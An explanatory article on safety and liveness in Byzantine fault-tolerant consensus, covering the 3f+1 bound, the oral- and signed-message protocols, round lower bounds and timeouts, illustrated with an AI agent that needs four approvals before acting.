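# Safety and liveness in Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus, and what they imply for an agent that needs several approvals

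## What do safety and liveness mean for a group that must agree?

Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus is the branch of computer science that studies how a group can reach one decision when some of its members may break down, fall silent or lie. The members are usually computers, such as copies of a database or controllers in an aircraft. Engineers run several so that the whole system keeps working when one fails, but this only helps if those still working all do the same thing. Konnov, Lazić and colleagues (2016), in *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification*, list cars, aircraft, replicated databases and cloud computing among the uses, and point out that faults are the norm in a large cloud. The central results concern how many faulty members a group can tolerate, and when it can guarantee both that it won't make a wrong decision and that it will reach a decision.

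The same two problems arise when only one party decides. Suppose an AI system that looks after a company's servers wants to delete an old archive. It has four advisors, some human and some AI. It acts only if all four approve, and it drops the proposal if any of them refuses. The agent may delete an archive that the company still needs, because all four advisors were mistaken or because an intruder had taken over their accounts. Or it may wait forever, because three advisors approve and the fourth never answers. The second failure is much easier to cause, because it takes only one advisor's silence rather than four wrong approvals.

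The terms "safety" and "liveness" apply both to a group that must agree and to an agent that collects approvals. The agent is not such a group, though, and which theorems about groups apply to it is a separate question.

### Members, faults and clocks

A group has n members, which computer scientists usually call processes, and they communicate by sending each other messages. The letter f stands for the largest number of faulty members under which a guarantee must still hold. (Konnov and colleagues instead write t for this bound and use f for the number that actually fail in a given run.) A protocol is the set of rules that each member follows. The guarantees of a protocol for n = 4 and f = 1 cover every run in which at most one of the four members is faulty. A run with two faulty members may still go well, but the protocol's designers don't guarantee it.

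Faults come in two main kinds. In a crash fault, a member stops and sends nothing more, but everything it sent before that was correct. In a Byzantine fault, a member may do anything. It may lie, stay silent, follow the rules for a while and then stop, or tell one colleague "yes" and another "no". Sending conflicting messages to different recipients is called equivocation. The word "Byzantine" comes from an allegory about generals of the Byzantine army, some of whom are traitors. The definition is deliberately broad enough to cover software bugs, hijacked machines and patient saboteurs, so the designer does not have to guess which will occur. However, tolerating Byzantine faults requires more than two thirds of the members to be honest, unless the design makes further assumptions.

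An honest member is one that follows the protocol. For an advisor, honesty means giving its real judgement, which can be a refusal. An advisor that rejects the deletion because the archive looks important is working as intended.

What an agent can conclude from an advisor's silence depends on which of three standard timing assumptions holds. In a synchronous system, message delays have a known upper bound. If a message takes at most d and an honest advisor needs at most w to think, the agent should have its answer within 2d + w, and a longer silence proves a fault. In an asynchronous system, every message eventually arrives, but there is no bound on the delay. If an advisor has said nothing for an hour, the agent cannot tell whether it has crashed or is slow. A partially synchronous system lies between these. Either a bound exists but is unknown, or a bound holds only after some unknown time.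 This describes the internet fairly well, since it usually delivers messages promptly but has slow periods of unpredictable length. A protocol whose guarantees hold in an asynchronous system also works in the other two, because it assumes less about timing.

Digital signatures are the other common assumption. A signature lets anyone who receives a message, even a forwarded one, check who wrote it, so a faulty member cannot forge a statement from an honest one. The faulty member can still stay silent, lie about its own views, or equivocate, although two conflicting statements under its signature are evidence against it.

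A group solves consensus when it meets three conditions. Each member starts with an input and is supposed to end with an output that it never changes; NYU's *Safety and Liveness*, a set of course notes on distributed systems, sets the problem up in this way, and allows a member to fail instead of producing its output. The conditions are:

- Agreement: all honest members decide the same value.
- Validity: the value is an admissible one. A common rule is that if all honest members start with the same value, they may decide only that value.
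- Termination: each honest member eventually decides.

All three apply only to honest members, because a Byzantine member can ignore any rule. Any two are easy to satisfy without the third. If every member decides "no" regardless of its input, they all agree and finish, but "no" is inadmissible if they all started with "yes". If each member decides its own input, they all finish with admissible values but may well disagree. If no member ever decides, they never disagree or choose an inadmissible value, but they also never finish.

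### What must not happen and what must happen

An observer can show that either of the first two groups failed by pointing to the moment when somebody decided wrongly, but there is no such moment for the last group, which never decides.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport named this difference. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) wrote that a correctness proof has to establish two essentially different types of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. One of his examples is a buffer that holds a limited number of messages, which one process fills and another empties. The safety property is that no process writes into a full buffer or reads from an empty one.

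In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) explains where the concepts of safety and liveness came from. In 1967, Robert Floyd had shown how to prove that an ordinary program can stop only with a correct result, and that it does stop. Few programs with several processes are supposed to stop at all, so Lamport needed a more general version of each property. He took the words "safety" and "liveness" from Petri nets, an older notation for concurrent systems, where they mean something else. The definitions stayed informal until Lamport made the definition of safety rigorous in 1984, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, at Cornell, did the same for liveness a year later.

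Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, s₀ s₁ s₂ and so on. If the system halts, its last state repeats forever. A property is simply a set of such sequences, namely the runs that count as acceptable, and a system has the property if all its possible runs lie in the set. Write Inf for the set of all infinite sequences of states and Fin for the set of all finite ones. For a run σ, write σᵢ for its first i states, and write αβ for the finite sequence α followed by the infinite sequence β. Then P is a safety property if and only if

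(∀σ ∈ Inf) [ σ ∉ P ⇒ (∃i ≥ 0) (∀β ∈ Inf) σᵢβ ∉ P ].

In words: if a run breaks the property, then there is some point in the run by which the damage is done, and no continuation from that point, however favourable, can repair it. P is a liveness property if and only if

(∀α ∈ Fin) (∃β ∈ Inf) αβ ∈ P.

A property is a liveness property if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still satisfy it. Alpern and Schneider argue that no looser definition of liveness would be reasonable. If some finite history had no continuation that satisfied the property, that history would itself be a bad thing that the property forbids, and the property would be at least partly a safety property.

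The bad thing that a safety property rules out has to occur at an identifiable point in a run, but the good thing that a liveness property requires does not. For example, "the agent keeps making progress forever" is a liveness property, and no single event fulfils it.

Safety and liveness also require different kinds of proof. A safety proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves. Lamport's buffer is safe because the number of messages in it starts at zero and no step can take it below zero or above b. A liveness proof usually uses a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. For the four-advisor agent, this could be the number of answers still outstanding, which would fall from four to zero. But the proof must also show that each drop will happen, and it cannot show this for the last drop if one advisor stays silent.

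The conditions of consensus, and the corresponding rules for the agent, sort as follows.

| Requirement | Kind | What a violation looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Safety | An honest member decides a value different from one that another honest member has already decided |
| Validity | Safety | An honest member decides an inadmissible value |
| Termination | Liveness | An honest member never decides; no single moment shows it |
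| The agent acts only with four approvals | Safety | The agent acts with three or fewer |
| The agent eventually acts or drops the proposal | Liveness | The agent waits forever; no single moment shows it |

Charron-Bost, Toueg and Basu (2000) observed that, when members can fail, some properties commonly taken for safety properties are technically liveness properties. Agreement, in the first row of the table, can be an example if it covers only members that never crash. Suppose member A decides "yes" and member B decides "no". If B crashes later, the condition never covered B, so there was no violation. By the definition above, a later event cannot repair a violation of a safety property in this way. Agreement is a safety property again if we either require it of every member that decides, including those that crash afterwards, or fix the list of members that count as honest before the run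 starts. The first option is sensible for crash faults but hopeless for Byzantine ones, and the table uses the second.

The term "freedom from deadlock" can also mislead, because it is used for both a safety property and a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider list it among the safety properties. By deadlock they mean a state one can point to, such as two processes each holding what the other needs. Lamport, in *Liveness*, a chapter of an online course, uses the same name, which he calls confusing, for a liveness property of processes that take turns with a shared resource. It requires that whenever some process is trying to get in, some process eventually does. An agent that waits for a silent advisor fails in Lamport's sense but not in Alpern and Schneider's, because nothing about its present state rules out an answer in the next minute.

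### Every requirement splits in two

Many requirements are part safety and part liveness. For example, "the agent waits for four approvals and then acts" forbids the agent from acting early, which is safety, and requires it to act eventually, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

To prove this, take any property P and let C be the set of all runs whose every finite beginning is also the beginning of some run in P. C contains P, and it is a safety property because any run outside C has a finite beginning that fits no run in P, and nothing added afterwards changes that. Now let L consist of the runs in P together with all the runs outside C. A run in both C and L must be in P, so the intersection of C and L is exactly P. L is a liveness property if every finite history α has a continuation in L.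 If some run in P begins with α, that run is such a continuation. If none does, every continuation of α lies outside C and hence in L.

Alpern and Schneider describe this using topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness. Two runs are near each other if they share a long common beginning. A set of runs is a safety property exactly when it is closed, meaning that it contains every run its members come arbitrarily near to. It is a liveness property exactly when it is dense, meaning that its members come arbitrarily near to every run. The theorem above is then an instance of the general fact that every set is the intersection of a closed set and a dense one. In *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, Manolios and Trefler (2003) later showed that the argument needs less structure than a topology, and extended it to properties of branching trees of possible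 futures.

Any property that a finite machine can check can be split mechanically into a safety part and a liveness part. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) start from an automaton that reads a run state by state and accepts it if it passes through certain marked positions infinitely often. To get the safety part, they delete every position from which the automaton can no longer reach a marked one, then mark all that remain. They apply this to total correctness, the requirement that a program stops with the right answer. The safety part is "if it stops, the answer is right", and the liveness part is, in essence, "it stops".

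A system can obey the safety half of a requirement and still reach a state from which it cannot meet the liveness half. This can happen because the definition of liveness lets β be any sequence of states, including sequences the system could never produce. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, calls a safety property and a liveness property "machine closed" if every finite history that satisfies the safety property has a continuation that satisfies both. In his example of a pair that is not machine closed, a number x starts at 1. The safety property is that x changes only by being multiplied by a whole number from 2 to 7, and the liveness property is that x is odd infinitely often. Once x has been multiplied by 2, no permitted step can make it odd again.

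The agent with four advisors is in the same position. Its safety rules are that it acts only after four approvals, that it drops the proposal only after a refusal, and that a crashed advisor sends nothing more. Its liveness rule is that it eventually acts or drops the proposal. If three advisors approve and the fourth crashes, the agent has broken no rule so far, but it can't go on to satisfy all of them, because the fourth advisor can no longer approve or refuse. So the pair of safety and liveness rules is not machine closed, and the history "three approvals, one crash" corresponds to the multiplication by 2. As long as a crash is possible, somebody has to loosen one of the safety rules, most likely the one about when the agent may act or the one about when it may drop the proposal, since rewording the liveness rule would not help.

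### Never acting keeps every prohibition

Suppose the company's engineers try to make the agent trustworthy by listing everything it must not do. It must not act with fewer than four approvals, act on a forged approval, or act twice on the same proposal. An agent that never does anything obeys every rule on this list, and would still do so if the engineers added more prohibitions.

Konnov and colleagues report as folklore in their field that designing a safe fault-tolerant algorithm is trivial, because it can "just do nothing". For example, a database that never commits a transaction never commits two in an inconsistent order. Lamport likewise notes that an algorithm trivially satisfies mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes must not use a shared resource at once, if no process ever uses the resource. A tool that checks only safety can therefore certify a useless program. Specifying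 only liveness is no better, since an agent that acts at once without asking anyone meets the requirement to act eventually.

"Safety" in the technical sense is narrower than in ordinary speech, so an idle agent can satisfy it and still allow harm. If the proposal had been to close a leaking valve instead of deleting an archive, an agent that waited forever would have obeyed every prohibition on the list while the valve kept leaking.

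In an asynchronous system, no fault-tolerant consensus protocol can guarantee both safety and liveness. Konnov and colleagues give this as the reason why liveness matters as much as safety in their field.

### A deadline is a safety property

"The agent gets its answer within one hour" is a safety property, although it is in a sense a stricter version of the liveness property "the agent eventually gets its answer". If the hour passes without an answer, the property is violated at that moment, and no later answer can undo the violation. Doing nothing satisfies safety properties that prohibit actions, but it cannot meet a deadline for acting.

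Lamport considers the objection that knowing a program will eventually stop is of little use if it might first run for a billion years. He replies that "it stops within a billion years" is a safety property, since the first billion years are enough to show whether it failed. In practice, such bounds are laborious to establish, so he considers liveness a useful compromise. A program that never stops will not stop in time, and working out why a program must stop often shows whether it will do so soon enough.

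Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, says that a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety, and traces this to the implicit "liveliness" of time. Formally, a run is a sequence of states, so one can write down a run in which the clock reads 59 minutes forever. A one-hour deadline is never missed in that run, yet no answer comes. Guaranteeing an answer therefore also requires the assumption that time moves on, which is itself a liveness property. Nobody doubts that real clocks advance, but the assumption matters for software, because a frozen process does not notice that its hour is up.

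In a synchronous system with a correctly chosen time limit, a missed deadline tells the agent that the advisor is faulty, but in an asynchronous system the agent learns only that the advisor is late. Lamport writes that a designer can almost always treat a timeout as an event that may occur at any moment, and that its exact timing should affect the system's speed but not its correctness. The choice between a ten-minute and a ten-hour limit should therefore affect only convenience. If the shorter limit could lead the agent to delete an archive wrongly, the fault is in what the agent does after a timeout, and a longer limit would only make the accident rarer.

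*Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, by Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, distinguishes the two kinds of property by what a finite observation can refute. It can always refute a safety property that has failed, but never a liveness property. If the agent has no deadline, the fourth advisor could still answer in the next minute, whether the silence has lasted an hour or a year. An engineer who watches only the agent can therefore never conclude that it has stalled for good.

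However, she may know more than she can observe. If she learns that the fourth advisor's account no longer exists, she can immediately conclude that no answer will come. She infers this from how the system works, not from how long the advisor has been silent. Lamport similarly notes that observation alone cannot show that a run will never reach some state, but someone who knows which algorithm produced the run may be able to infer it.

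Automatic checkers for liveness depend on this. Konnov and colleagues look for violations shaped like a lasso, with a finite opening followed by a loop that the system can repeat forever without doing what it should. This gives the checker a finite description of an infinite wait. They proved that for a large class of vote-counting algorithms, if a violation exists, then one exists whose length does not depend on the number of members, so a bounded search covers groups of every size. They used this method to check both safety and liveness for ten published fault-tolerant algorithms, while earlier work had scaled to only two.

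## Why must more than two thirds of the generals be loyal?

Before 1980, engineers generally assumed that three computers could survive the failure of one, because the two good ones would outvote it. This works if the broken computer crashes or gives everyone the same wrong answer, but not if it sends "yes" to one good computer and "no" to the other. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine faults, unless its members can prove to each other what a third member told them. Tolerating one fault therefore takes four computers, and tolerating two takes seven.

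The problem came from aviation. In 1973 NASA asked SRI, a research institute in California, to build SIFT, an experimental computer to control an aeroplane's safety-critical functions, according to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*. SIFT's processors had to agree on the time, sensor readings and the results of diagnostic tests. Pease and colleagues admit that the team at first "naively assumed" that simple majority voting would handle all three. Lamport, in a note on the project overview *SIFT* (Wensley, Goldberg and colleagues, 1978), calls the Byzantine generals problem and its solutions perhaps the project's most notable product.

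The theorem was published in 1980, two years before it was described in terms of generals. Lamport had noticed that the well-known dining philosophers puzzle got more attention than he thought it deserved, and concluded that a problem needs a story to attract attention. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) therefore replaced the processors with generals, some of them traitors. The generals were originally Albanian, but this changed after a colleague pointed out that Albanians might read the paper. Knowledge of the problem still spread slowly. In a note on the 1980 paper, Lamport reports that a former Boeing employee told him in 1997 that the company's designers of passenger planes had known of the problem since 1986, but those working on military aircraft and the space station in the late 1980s and early 1990s did not understand it.

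### Why a vote is not enough

A majority vote among processors works only if all the nonfaulty ones produce the same output, and for that they need the same input. But each input comes from a single component, such as one radar or one clock, and a faulty component can give different values to different processors. Lamport and colleagues point out that connecting all the processors to the same wire doesn't help, because one may read a weak signal as a 0 and another as a 1. The processors therefore have to compare the values they received, and a faulty processor can misreport its value.

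Averaging fails in the same way. Suppose two good clocks read 10 and 12, and a faulty third clock reports 8 to the first and 14 to the second. The first computes an average of 10 and the second an average of 12, so the good clocks are as far apart as before.

In the story, several divisions of an army surround a city, and their generals can communicate only by messenger. Each general forms an opinion, and they must all agree on one plan. If every loyal general had the same list of opinions, each could take the majority opinion and reach the same result. A few traitors could then change the plan only if the loyal generals were almost evenly split, in which case neither plan would be a bad one. But it is difficult to get the same list to everyone, because a traitor may tell one general "attack" and another "retreat".

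It is enough to solve this for one general's opinion and then repeat the solution for each of the others. So Lamport and colleagues consider one commander who sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants, and they require two conditions, which they call the interactive consistency conditions:

- IC1: All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- IC2: If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

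IC1 is the agreement condition of consensus, and IC2 is a form of validity. If the commander is loyal, IC1 follows from IC2, so IC1 matters only when he is a traitor. *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3* (Roughgarden, 2021) calls the problem Byzantine broadcast and adds termination as an explicit third requirement. In broadcast, only the commander starts with a value, whereas in consensus every member does.

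### Three generals cannot cope with one traitor

The generals send what Lamport and colleagues call oral messages, whose contents the sender controls entirely. A lieutenant can claim that the commander said "retreat", and nobody can check. Suppose some protocol satisfied IC1 and IC2 for a commander and two lieutenants, one of whom may be a traitor.

In the first case, a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that he had received an order to retreat. IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.

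Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 truthfully that the commander said to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he must attack again.

Lieutenant 2 has received the opposite messages, "retreat" from the commander and "he said attack" from Lieutenant 1. For all he knows, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 is lying, so he must obey the order to retreat. One loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, which violates IC1, so no such protocol exists. Roughgarden explains that an honest member can work out that one of the other two is faulty, but not which one, because either could be framing the other.

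Larger groups fail too if a third of their members may be traitors. Suppose a protocol let six generals cope with two traitors. Three generals could use it by each playing two of the six. The real commander would play the imaginary commander and one imaginary lieutenant, and each real lieutenant would play two imaginary lieutenants. One real traitor would control only two imaginary generals, which the protocol can tolerate, so all the loyal imaginary lieutenants would obey the same order. Each real lieutenant would then obey the order his imaginary lieutenants settled on. This would solve the problem for three generals with one traitor, which is impossible. The same construction works for any group of three or more generals with n ≤ 3f, because one can divide the group into three parts of at most f each.

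### A plausible argument is not yet a proof

Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be "very suspicious of such nonrigorous reasoning" as their own argument about three generals. They had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and knew of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning was more likely to go wrong. One gap in their argument is that it considers only a single exchange of reports. Another protocol might have the lieutenants question each other for a hundred rounds until the traitor contradicted himself, so a proof has to show that the traitor can stay consistent however long the questioning lasts.

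Pease and colleagues had already given such a proof. They describe a run by listing the value reported along every chain of hearsay, such as "B says that C told him that A's value is 1", with no limit on the length of the chain. They then split the n ≤ 3f processors into three groups, A, B and C, with at most f members each, and construct three runs:

| Run | Faulty group | Value held by group C | What the run establishes |
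|---|---|---|---|
| α | B | v | A must record v for C, because C is honest |
| β | A | v′ | B must record v′ for C, because C is honest |
| σ | C | It shows v to A and v′ to B | A receives the same messages as in α, and B the same as in β |

So in run σ, the honest members of A record v and the honest members of B record v′ for the same processors. Pease and colleagues define the lies recursively so that the runs look identical along chains of every length, which means that more rounds of questioning cannot help.

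Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986), in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, published a shorter proof, which Roughgarden presents as a thought experiment with six machines. Take any supposed protocol for three generals and install two copies of each general's program on separate machines. Connect the machines in a ring in the order C, L1, L2\*, C\*, L1\*, L2 and back to C. Here C is a commander with the order "attack", C\* is a commander with the order "retreat", and the other four are lieutenants. Each machine communicates with two neighbours, as it would in an ordinary group of three. Nobody designed the protocol for such a ring, but it will run. Three pairs of neighbours then lead to a contradiction:

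- C and L1 receive the messages they would receive in a real group of three whose Lieutenant 2 is a traitor. The commander in that group is loyal and orders an attack, so by IC2 L1 must attack.
- L2\* and C\* receive the messages they would receive in a real group whose Lieutenant 1 is a traitor. By IC2, L2\* must retreat.
- L1 and L2\* receive the messages they would receive in a real group whose commander is a traitor. By IC1, they must obey the same order.

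In each case the traitor produces his lies by running the other four programs himself and passing on their messages. Those programs generate consistent messages, so he doesn't have to understand the protocol or make up a story. According to a post on the blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019), the general condition for the bound is that the adversary can simulate n + f members, four in this example. The bound also covers protocols that toss coins, even if they are allowed to fail with a small constant probability.

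Lamport and colleagues show that more than two thirds of the generals must be loyal even if they only need to agree approximately. Suppose three generals, one of whom may be a traitor, had a way to ensure that loyal lieutenants attack within ten minutes of each other, and within ten minutes of the time that a loyal commander names. The commander could then use "1:00" to mean attack and "2:00" to mean retreat. A lieutenant who ends up with 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who ends up with 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant with a time in between asks his colleague and copies his decision, or retreats if the colleague is also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants' times can't lead them to opposite decisions, because the times differ by at most ten minutes. This method would solve the original problem for three generals, which is impossible.

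### Four generals can

With a fourth general, a simple protocol works. Lamport and colleagues call it OM(1), for "oral messages" with at most one traitor. It rests on three assumptions about the messengers:

- A1: They deliver every message correctly.
- A2: The receiver knows who sent the message.
- A3: The receiver can detect the absence of a message.

The protocol has three steps. First, the commander sends his order to each of the three lieutenants, and a lieutenant who gets nothing writes down RETREAT. Next, each lieutenant sends what he has written down to the other two, and again a missing message counts as RETREAT. Finally, each lieutenant takes the majority of his three values, one from the commander and two from his colleagues. If there is no majority, he retreats.

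Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor who reports "retreat" to Lieutenant 1 and sends nothing to Lieutenant 2.

| Loyal lieutenant | From the commander | From his colleagues | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 1 | attack | attack (from 2), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Lieutenant 2 | attack | attack (from 1), nothing, so RETREAT (from 3) | attack |

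Both loyal lieutenants obey the commander because Lieutenant 3 controls only one of the three values each of them holds, and the other two are correct.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and sends nothing to Lieutenant 3.

| Loyal lieutenant | From the commander | From his colleagues | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 1 | attack | retreat (from 2), retreat (from 3) | retreat |
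| Lieutenant 2 | retreat | attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | retreat |
| Lieutenant 3 | nothing, so RETREAT | attack (from 1), retreat (from 2) | retreat |

Since the commander is the only traitor, the three lieutenants relay his orders honestly. Each ends up with one "attack" and two "retreats", so they all retreat. They would agree even if the commander had sent each of them a different order, because they would all find no majority. With only three generals, each lieutenant would hold just two values, and a lying colleague could produce a tie. The loyal lieutenant would then retreat even though a loyal commander had ordered an attack.

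### The cost of more traitors

With two or more possible traitors, a lieutenant may relay different versions of the commander's order to different lieutenants. OM(f) therefore treats each relay as a new instance of the original problem. Each lieutenant acts as commander in a smaller protocol, OM(f − 1), to send the value he received to the remaining lieutenants. The recursion ends at OM(0), in which the receivers accept what they are sent.

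We can prove that this works by induction on f. If the commander is a traitor, at most f − 1 of the n − 1 lieutenants are traitors. Since n > 3f, it follows that n − 1 > 3(f − 1), so the smaller protocols work. All loyal lieutenants obtain the same list of values and therefore the same majority.

If the commander is loyal, all f traitors may be among the lieutenants, which is more than OM(f − 1) can fully handle. But only IC2 matters in this case, and it is easier to satisfy. Lamport and colleagues show that OM(m) satisfies IC2 against k traitors whenever n > 2k + m. For example, if two of seven generals are traitors, the six lieutenants relay the order using OM(1). Since 6 is greater than 2 × 2 + 1, every value that a loyal lieutenant relays reaches the other loyal lieutenants intact, and the four loyal lieutenants outvote the two traitors.

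The number of messages grows quickly. Imperial College London's lecture notes *The Byzantine Generals Problem* count n − 1 messages in the first round, (n − 1)(n − 2) in the second, and so on for f + 1 rounds. For the smallest possible groups, this gives the following totals.

| Traitors tolerated (f) | Generals (3f + 1) | Rounds (f + 1) | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 156 |
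| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,609 |
| 4 | 13 | 5 | 108,384 |

Engineers can combine many of these messages, but Lamport and colleagues still expected the number to be large. *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982) soon presented a protocol for unsigned messages that needs at most on the order of n⁵ messages, although it takes 4f + 4 rounds instead of f + 1. OM's exponential number of messages is therefore not inherent to the problem, unlike the limit of one third.

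### Signatures expose a lying commander

Under assumption A2, a lieutenant knows who sent him a message but can't prove it to anyone else. Signatures let him prove it, and Lamport and colleagues add them as a fourth assumption, A4.

Signatures remove the ambiguity that kept the three generals from reaching agreement. To claim that the commander said "retreat", Lieutenant 2 must now produce a retreat order with the commander's signature. If the commander is loyal and ordered an attack, no such order exists. If Lieutenant 2 does produce one, Lieutenant 1 has two conflicting orders that only the commander could have signed, so he knows the commander is the traitor. The impossibility proof with six machines also fails, because the traitor cannot forge the signatures he would need to run convincing copies of loyal generals.

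The signed-message protocol, SM(f), works as follows:

1. The commander signs his order and sends it to every lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant keeps a set of the orders he has seen. When he receives a properly signed order that is not in the set, he adds it. If fewer than f lieutenants have signed the message, he adds his own signature and sends it to all the lieutenants who have not signed it.
3. When no more messages can arrive, each lieutenant applies the same fixed rule to his set. If it contains one order, he obeys it. If it is empty, he retreats. If it contains several, any rule will do as long as everyone uses the same one.

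If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant's set contains only his order, because nobody can forge another, so IC2 holds. If he is a traitor, the loyal lieutenants must end up with identical sets. A loyal lieutenant who receives a new order with fewer than f lieutenants' signatures passes it on. If the order has f lieutenants' signatures, at least one of those signers is loyal, since the commander is a traitor and at most f − 1 lieutenants can be. That loyal signer has already sent the order to everyone else. In both cases, an order that reaches one loyal lieutenant reaches them all, so their sets are identical.

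The argument for SM doesn't depend on the proportion of traitors. With ten generals, eight of them traitors, SM(8) still ensures that the two loyal generals follow the same order. SM also works if traitors forge each other's signatures. OM needs a well-connected network, but a version of SM works whenever the loyal generals can reach each other through a chain of loyal generals.

### What signatures do not save

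SM(f) takes f + 1 rounds. If it stopped earlier, a traitor could use the last round to show an order to some loyal lieutenants but not others. Suppose two of four generals, the commander and Lieutenant 3, are traitors. The commander sends everyone a signed order to attack, and secretly gives Lieutenant 3 a signed order to retreat. In the second round, Lieutenant 3 shows the retreat order only to Lieutenant 1. If the protocol stopped there, Lieutenant 1 would hold two orders and Lieutenant 2 only one, and they might act differently. In the third round, Lieutenant 1 passes the retreat order to Lieutenant 2.

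Dolev and Strong proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement in f rounds or fewer if n > f + 1, whatever kind of message it uses. This is true even if the faulty members only fail to relay messages. Their proof starts from a run in which the commander orders an attack and everyone is correct, and changes it one message at a time. With only f rounds, they can arrange the changes so that at each step some correct member sees no difference. That member's decision stays the same, and so, by IC1, does everyone else's. This chain of runs ends with one in which the commander sends nothing. A similar chain starts from a run in which he orders a retreat and ends with the same run. The decision would therefore be the same for both orders, which contradicts IC2.

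Dolev and Strong also reduced the number of messages to the order of n² by having each member relay only the first two orders it sees, since two are enough to prove the commander faulty. Decentralized Thoughts presents the Dolev–Strong protocol in its modern form, for any f < n, and Wan and colleagues (2025) still measure newer protocols against its f + 1 rounds. Dolev and Strong suggested looking for protocols that only probably reach agreement to get around this limit.

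Only broadcast, where a single commander has an order to send, can tolerate any number of traitors. *Reducing Round Complexity of Byzantine Broadcast* notes that consensus still requires an honest majority if every member starts with its own input. Suppose half the members start with "attack" and half with "retreat", and all of them, including the traitors, follow the protocol. The traitors could be the "retreat" half, in which case the others must decide "attack", or the "attack" half, in which case the others must decide "retreat". Signatures don't help members tell these cases apart, because nobody has forged anything or contradicted himself. Lenzen, Loss and colleagues (2026) add that broadcast needs only f + 1 members who can sign, and that consensus needs only an honest majority in addition.

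Signatures lower the requirement for consensus from 3f + 1 members to 2f + 1 when message delays have a known limit, but not when the delays are unknown. In his note on the 1980 paper, Lamport complains that designers often use the larger group because they think signatures take a lot of resources. A signature can be as simple as multiplying the message by a secret number if the only danger is random malfunction, but protecting against an intelligent attacker requires real cryptography. Each message also needs a serial number so that a traitor can't reuse an old signed order.

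### Silence has to count as an answer

A traitor's simplest attack is to send nothing. If the lieutenants in OM(1) waited for all three values, one silent general could keep them waiting forever without breaking IC1 or IC2. The protocol ends only because assumption A3 lets a lieutenant detect that a message is missing, and he can then use the default order RETREAT in its place.

In practice, a general detects a missing message by using a timeout. Lamport and colleagues show that timeouts require a known maximum time μ for producing and delivering a message, and clocks that differ by at most a known amount τ. If a loyal general is due to start producing a message at time T on his clock, it will arrive by T + μ + τ on the receiver's clock. In SM(f), a lieutenant waits until T₀ + k(μ + τ) for a message with k signatures, where T₀ is the starting time. With μ = 50 milliseconds, τ = 10 milliseconds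 and f = 2, every lieutenant can decide after 180 milliseconds.

This gives both protocols liveness. The liveness proof uses the number of rounds left as the quantity that falls. Each round ends at a set time on the clock, whether or not the messages have arrived, so traitors cannot prolong it. Synchronised clocks, or something equivalent, are essential. Lamport and colleagues report, without giving the proof, that a known upper limit on delays is not enough if messages can also travel arbitrarily fast and the generals cannot synchronise their clocks. This holds even if the traitors do nothing worse than fail to send messages.

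The default doesn't have to be a good order. In the four-processor procedure of Pease and colleagues, a processor that misses an expected message picks a value at random and uses it instead. This is harmless because the later majority vote can tolerate one arbitrary value. But when the vote produces no majority, every honest processor has to use the same default, NIL. Dolev and Strong likewise use a common default that means "the sender is faulty".

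IC1 and IC2 would hold equally well if the default were ATTACK, so they don't settle whether retreating is wise. With RETREAT as the default, a traitorous commander can stay silent and make the whole army retreat from a city it could have taken, without violating either condition. An agent that drops its proposal when it gets no answer also relies on a default, although its role is closer to the commander's than to a lieutenant's. In both cases, the designer has to decide in advance which mistake to risk when no message arrives.

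The timeout also works only if messages arrive within the assumed delay. Suppose all four generals in OM(1) are loyal and the commander orders an attack, but his messages to Lieutenants 2 and 3 arrive late. Both record RETREAT and tell the other lieutenants, so all three lieutenants retreat. This does not formally violate the guarantee, because a general whose messages arrive late counts as faulty, and IC2 protects only a loyal commander's order. But a congested network can delay many generals' messages at once. If more than f generals are late or treacherous, the protocol still finishes on schedule, but some loyal lieutenants may attack while others retreat.

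## Why can no fully asynchronous protocol guarantee a decision?

The generals' protocols finish on schedule because each loyal general can tell when a message is overdue and use a default instead. In an asynchronous system, delays have no limit, so no message is ever overdue. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that in such a system, any deterministic protocol that never lets two processes disagree can run forever without deciding if even one process might crash. This holds even if no process lies and no message is lost, so signatures, which only expose lies, don't help. Adding processes doesn't help either, because the theorem still applies to a thousand processes of which at most one may crash.

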